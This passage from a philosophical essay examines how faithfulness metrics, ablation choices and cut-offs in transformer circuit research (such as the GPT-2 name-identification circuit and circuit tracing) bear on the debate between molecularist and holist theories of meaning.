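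Measuring faithfulness alone would have missed the problem. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. The two groups have opposite effects that partly cancel, so leaving both out changes little. When the name movers are removed from both the simpler circuit and the full model, the circuit does much worse because it has no backups. However, the part-by-part search found similarly large gaps between each of the two circuits and the full model.

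The 87% figure also overstates how much the 26 heads do on their own. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running normally, and when they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. So the figure measures the performance of the 26 heads together with all 12 MLP layers and the average output of the other heads.

### Why the score moves

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the name circuit's faithfulness in several reasonable ways. They expressed it as a percentage of the full model's logit difference, and found that small changes to the test moved the score a long way:

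| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use a head's output on one other text instead of its average | Lower |
| Ignore which word positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more texts to calculate the average output | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each sentence, instead of dividing one average by the other | Much higher |

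Wang and colleagues described their circuit as particular connections at particular words. When Miller and colleagues tested the circuit in that form, its median score was well over 100%, meaning that it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This can happen because some of the excluded parts work against the right answer.

Arithmetic explains the last row of the table. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. But the circuit scores 75% on the first sentence and 500% on the second, which average about 288%. The circuit matches the model on average, but not on many individual sentences. Its scores on real sentences also varied widely, with some in the tens of thousands of per cent.

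Circuits defined by individual connections don't always score higher than circuits defined by whole components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits for continuing a repeated sequence. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the circuits kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections the search had selected. Much of a circuit's apparent success can therefore come from connections that the search didn't select.

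Some of these choices also change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each point in a string, it outputs the share of characters so far that are x's. One connection carries only information about position. Replacing its signal with the signal from another string changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so by this test the circuit doesn't need the connection. Setting the signal to zero removes the position information, and by this test the circuit does need it. The results don't determine whether keeping track of position is part of the task, so the researcher has to decide.

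The name circuit's task also depends on the type of ablation. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Under zero ablation, it would also have to determine that a name is needed.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Faithfulness scores might vary and still be useful for choosing between circuits, as long as the better circuit usually scored higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this in October 2026. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size in two ways:

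1. On 100 prompts, they measured how closely each circuit's probabilities for the next token matched the full model's. This is a standard faithfulness score.
2. On 100 new prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including its mistakes. (For the task of completing a year, they checked only whether the predicted year was late enough.)

If the circuit with the better score in the first step did worse in the second, they counted the pair as misranked.

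They used 14 tasks: four from ordinary language models with published circuits, including tasks about names and years, and ten from small models built around a known computation. They made pairs without a search algorithm by swapping some of a known circuit's parts for parts outside it. When they filled in the excluded connections with signals from other prompts, the score misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of these altered pairs, depending on the task.

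The problem was more common among circuits found by four popular search methods. In the ordinary language models, the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these mistakes were small, since the circuit with the better score agreed with the model only one or two percentage points less often than the other, on average. Zero ablation caused more serious errors. Among the altered circuits for the year task, it raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuit with the better score agreed with the model 25.5 percentage points less often, on average.

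Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call *context distortion*. The parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from the parts outside it. When a researcher replaces those signals, the circuit runs under unfamiliar conditions, and the score partly measures how well it works under them.

Geng and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 misranked pairs by restoring some of the original signals, without changing which connections belonged to either circuit. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough, typically the group feeding into a single component. They tried up to 50 combinations for each pair, so some successes were to be expected, but they counted a correction only if it also worked on new prompts.

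Their second measure has a milder form of the same weakness, because they also ran the circuits with signals from other prompts when they counted matching answers. It tests a circuit better than the score does, but it still doesn't directly show what the circuit does inside the intact model.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even a perfect score might not be unique to one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

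Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. On average, about 536 assignments fitted a circuit's activations. Keeping only the simplest circuits still left more than one.

These results may exaggerate the problem for language models. The number of possible explanations fell as networks learned more operations at once, up to about four, and a language model learns many tasks. But larger networks had more possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to large models, but they want anyone who thinks the problem disappears there to show why.

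A molecularist can treat the 85 circuits as different realisers of one role. The 536 interpretations are a harder problem for the cluster reading, because they assign different steps to the same neurons. A cluster consists of inferences, so researchers can't identify one by finding the right parts unless they can also tell which inferences those parts carry out.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found two very different circuits for the name task in GPT-2. The researchers searched for a circuit that still works when every other connection is set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and share only 96. Both scored the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. The researchers call the overlap close to chance, although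 two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 connections.

The circuits found in twenty searches of this kind shared only 11 connections, and three of those were enough to choose the right name 86.7% of the time. The three form a single path from the input, through the first MLP layer and head 10.7, to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which may explain the result. With no input to its queries or keys, the head attends equally to every word, and it lowers the score of whatever it attends to. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the score of "John" falls further. If so, the three connections get most answers right by lowering a name's score each time it occurs, without the steps that Wang and colleagues describe.

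Other results suggest that circuits can look more different than they are. Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits in five models, using words that ranged from common to rare. Circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but the connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that they had trained to follow two separate rules. They conclude that a search algorithm picks one of many circuits that can do the same job, like degenerate parts in biology.

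The size of the common core depends on the search. Chen, Jin and colleagues used the same algorithm as Bayat Makou and colleagues and varied only the order in which it considered the heads. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, and 174 connections appeared in every circuit. With another algorithm, circuits overlapped much more if they had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens than if they only had to favour the right name. The stricter test therefore narrows the choice of circuits, but it also brings in connections that have little to do with the task.

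### What newer methods leave out

Newer methods trace features instead of whole heads, and they make it easier to see what is missing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind Anthropic's study of opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which substitutes features for the MLP layers. In a small 18-layer model, the version with the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (These were fairly hard prompts, on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.)

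To study a single prompt, the researchers add the substitute's errors back in as *error terms*. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error terms or trace where they come from. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues traced about 61% of the influence on the answer back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. The figure was 80% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for partly explained steps. They call this measure completeness, but unlike Wang and colleagues' criterion, it doesn't involve ablating anything.

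These figures don't cover how the model computes its attention patterns, which the method takes as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the method traces the answer, "Sally", back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. The published diagrams also simplify the full graphs, often omitting features that Ameisen and colleagues consider boring but necessary, such as one that indicates that the prompt is a maths problem.

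Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They simplified the diagram of the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin to make it readable, so its neatness is weak evidence that few parts of the model are involved.

The connections in an ordinary model form a dense web that no human can easily decipher, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains. OpenAI therefore trained models in which most of the weights were forced to be zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that these models' circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. The circuits could do the tasks without the rest of the model, and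 removing them severely damaged the model's performance. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that researchers can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which they can't do in ordinary models.

This is the best evidence so far that a network trained on text can contain small, self-contained circuits. But greater sparsity makes the models less capable, and OpenAI had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The results therefore show what a model can be like, but provide little evidence about the circuits in Claude or ChatGPT.

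### The argument from the remainder

A holist could use the missing parts to argue as follows:

1. No circuit fully reproduces a model's behaviour, because the rest of the network always contributes something.
2. Whatever contributes to a behaviour helps to fix it.
3. So only the whole network fixes any behaviour.
4. If a model's behaviour shows what its words mean, those meanings depend on the whole network, as holism says.

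No one seems to have published this argument. Its first premise is plausible only if "fully" sets a demanding standard. Chen, Jin and colleagues' circuits choose between two names perfectly with about 4% of the model's connections. Matching the model's probability for every token is much harder. OpenAI's researchers could make their circuits as accurate as they liked, but only by adding connections.

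The second premise leaves out what the rest of the network contributes. The name circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when the other heads' outputs were replaced with averages, which preserve grammar but not which name occurs twice. Much of what those heads contribute on this task therefore seems to be background that would be the same for any similar sentence. Some of the rest may be noise, such as interference between unrelated features. A behaviour can depend on background that isn't part of a word's meaning, just as people need working lungs to say that bachelors are unmarried, though lungs aren't part of what "bachelor" means.

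The experiment doesn't show that everything outside the circuit is background. The MLP layers kept all their information about the particular sentence, and contributions from the other heads may have cancelled out. Geng and colleagues suggest distinguishing the computation a circuit performs from the supporting context it needs. A researcher could apply this distinction to a word by giving the rest of the network, including the MLP layers, signals from a sentence with the same grammar but different content. If the model still makes the inference, the rest of the network was only providing support.

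A conclusion about behaviour also doesn't directly support one about meaning, because molecularists never said that an inference cluster explains everything people do with a word. Whether someone calls a man a bachelor depends partly on what they know about him, how polite they are and what they are talking about. The inference from "killed" to "dead" would also still be a single inference even if the whole network took part in it.

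This defends molecularism but gives little support to the cluster reading. If meaning explains only part of how a model uses a word, a circuit that perfectly reproduced that use would include many parts that have nothing to do with meaning. A more faithful circuit could therefore match the cluster less closely.

### Where to draw the line

To find a circuit, researchers usually rank parts by importance and keep those above some cut-off. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. Ameisen and colleagues show what happens to one graph, for a prompt about an acronym, as the cut-off changes:

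| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Any of these could be "the circuit", depending on how much detail the researcher wants. But a molecularist needs a line between the inferences that constitute a meaning and those that are incidental to it. If the researcher chose where the circuit ends, she assumed that line instead of finding it.

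The researcher also chooses the prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on an equal mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, but a circuit found on either task alone was not. A researcher who mixes prompts about killing and death with prompts about killing and prison may well get a single circuit that does well on both, with no sign that it combines a candidate for the meaning of "kill" with a fact about the law.

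Block's comparison with baldness is a natural reply. A name mover clearly belongs to the name circuit and an idle head clearly doesn't, even if there are doubtful cases in between. This is a good defence of circuits, because an engineer who wants to know which heads matter most doesn't need a sharp boundary.

The comparison with baldness works less well for clusters. We know that baldness depends on hair, so the only uncertainty is how much hair is enough. With meaning, we also disagree about what to measure. We could measure each part's effect on the logit, but a part that supplies the location of Dallas can have a large effect without being part of what "Dallas" means. Even the ranking of parts by effect depends on how the researcher ablates them, whereas the amount of hair on a man's head doesn't depend on how we measure it.

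Block says that the argument he rejects "is onto something". But holists and molecularists both say that some inferences constitute meanings. If those inferences must be true in virtue of meaning alone, Quine's attack on the notion of truth in virtue of meaning threatens both views, so the threshold problem is not an argument for holism.

Block also questions whether an inference has to be true by meaning alone to be part of a meaning. He imagines a planet where people use "water" for the same substance as we do but use "liquid" mostly for fine-grained solids that look like liquids. There, "water is a liquid" is false, even though the inference from "water" to "liquid" is as good a candidate for part of the meaning as any. If Block is right, a defender of the cluster reading doesn't have to find inferences that are true by meaning alone inside a language model, but she still needs some other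 way to tell which inferences matter to meaning.

She might reply that the exact cut-off is unimportant because a few parts account for most of the behaviour. There is good evidence for this. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, the most important 27 nodes account for 0.58 of the score, the next 28 add 0.12, and the 99 after the first 137 add only 0.04. OpenAI's circuits are small too. In an otherwise intact GPT-2, removing any one of Chen, Jin and colleagues' three connections hardly affected accuracy on the name task, but removing any two reduced it from 100% to about 31%.

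Importance in the acronym graph declines gradually, with no sudden drop to mark a natural boundary. A concentration of importance in one cluster could show only that the cluster is bounded, not that it is privileged.

A cut-off based on stability would suit a molecularist better. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a separate circuit for each of up to 1,000 prompts, then defines the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least a share $P$ of those circuits. If the prompts were varied uses of one word, 100% would be a less arbitrary choice of $P$ than most, because it would pick out the components that the model relies on every time.

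This would be closer to finding a boundary than assuming one, but one unusual sentence could exclude a component that belongs inside it. The result would also include general machinery, such as the first MLP layer, that the model needs for every word. To exclude this machinery, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment with many other words and subtract whatever the results had in common. If a small, stable set of parts or features remained for each word, the cluster reading would have some direct support.
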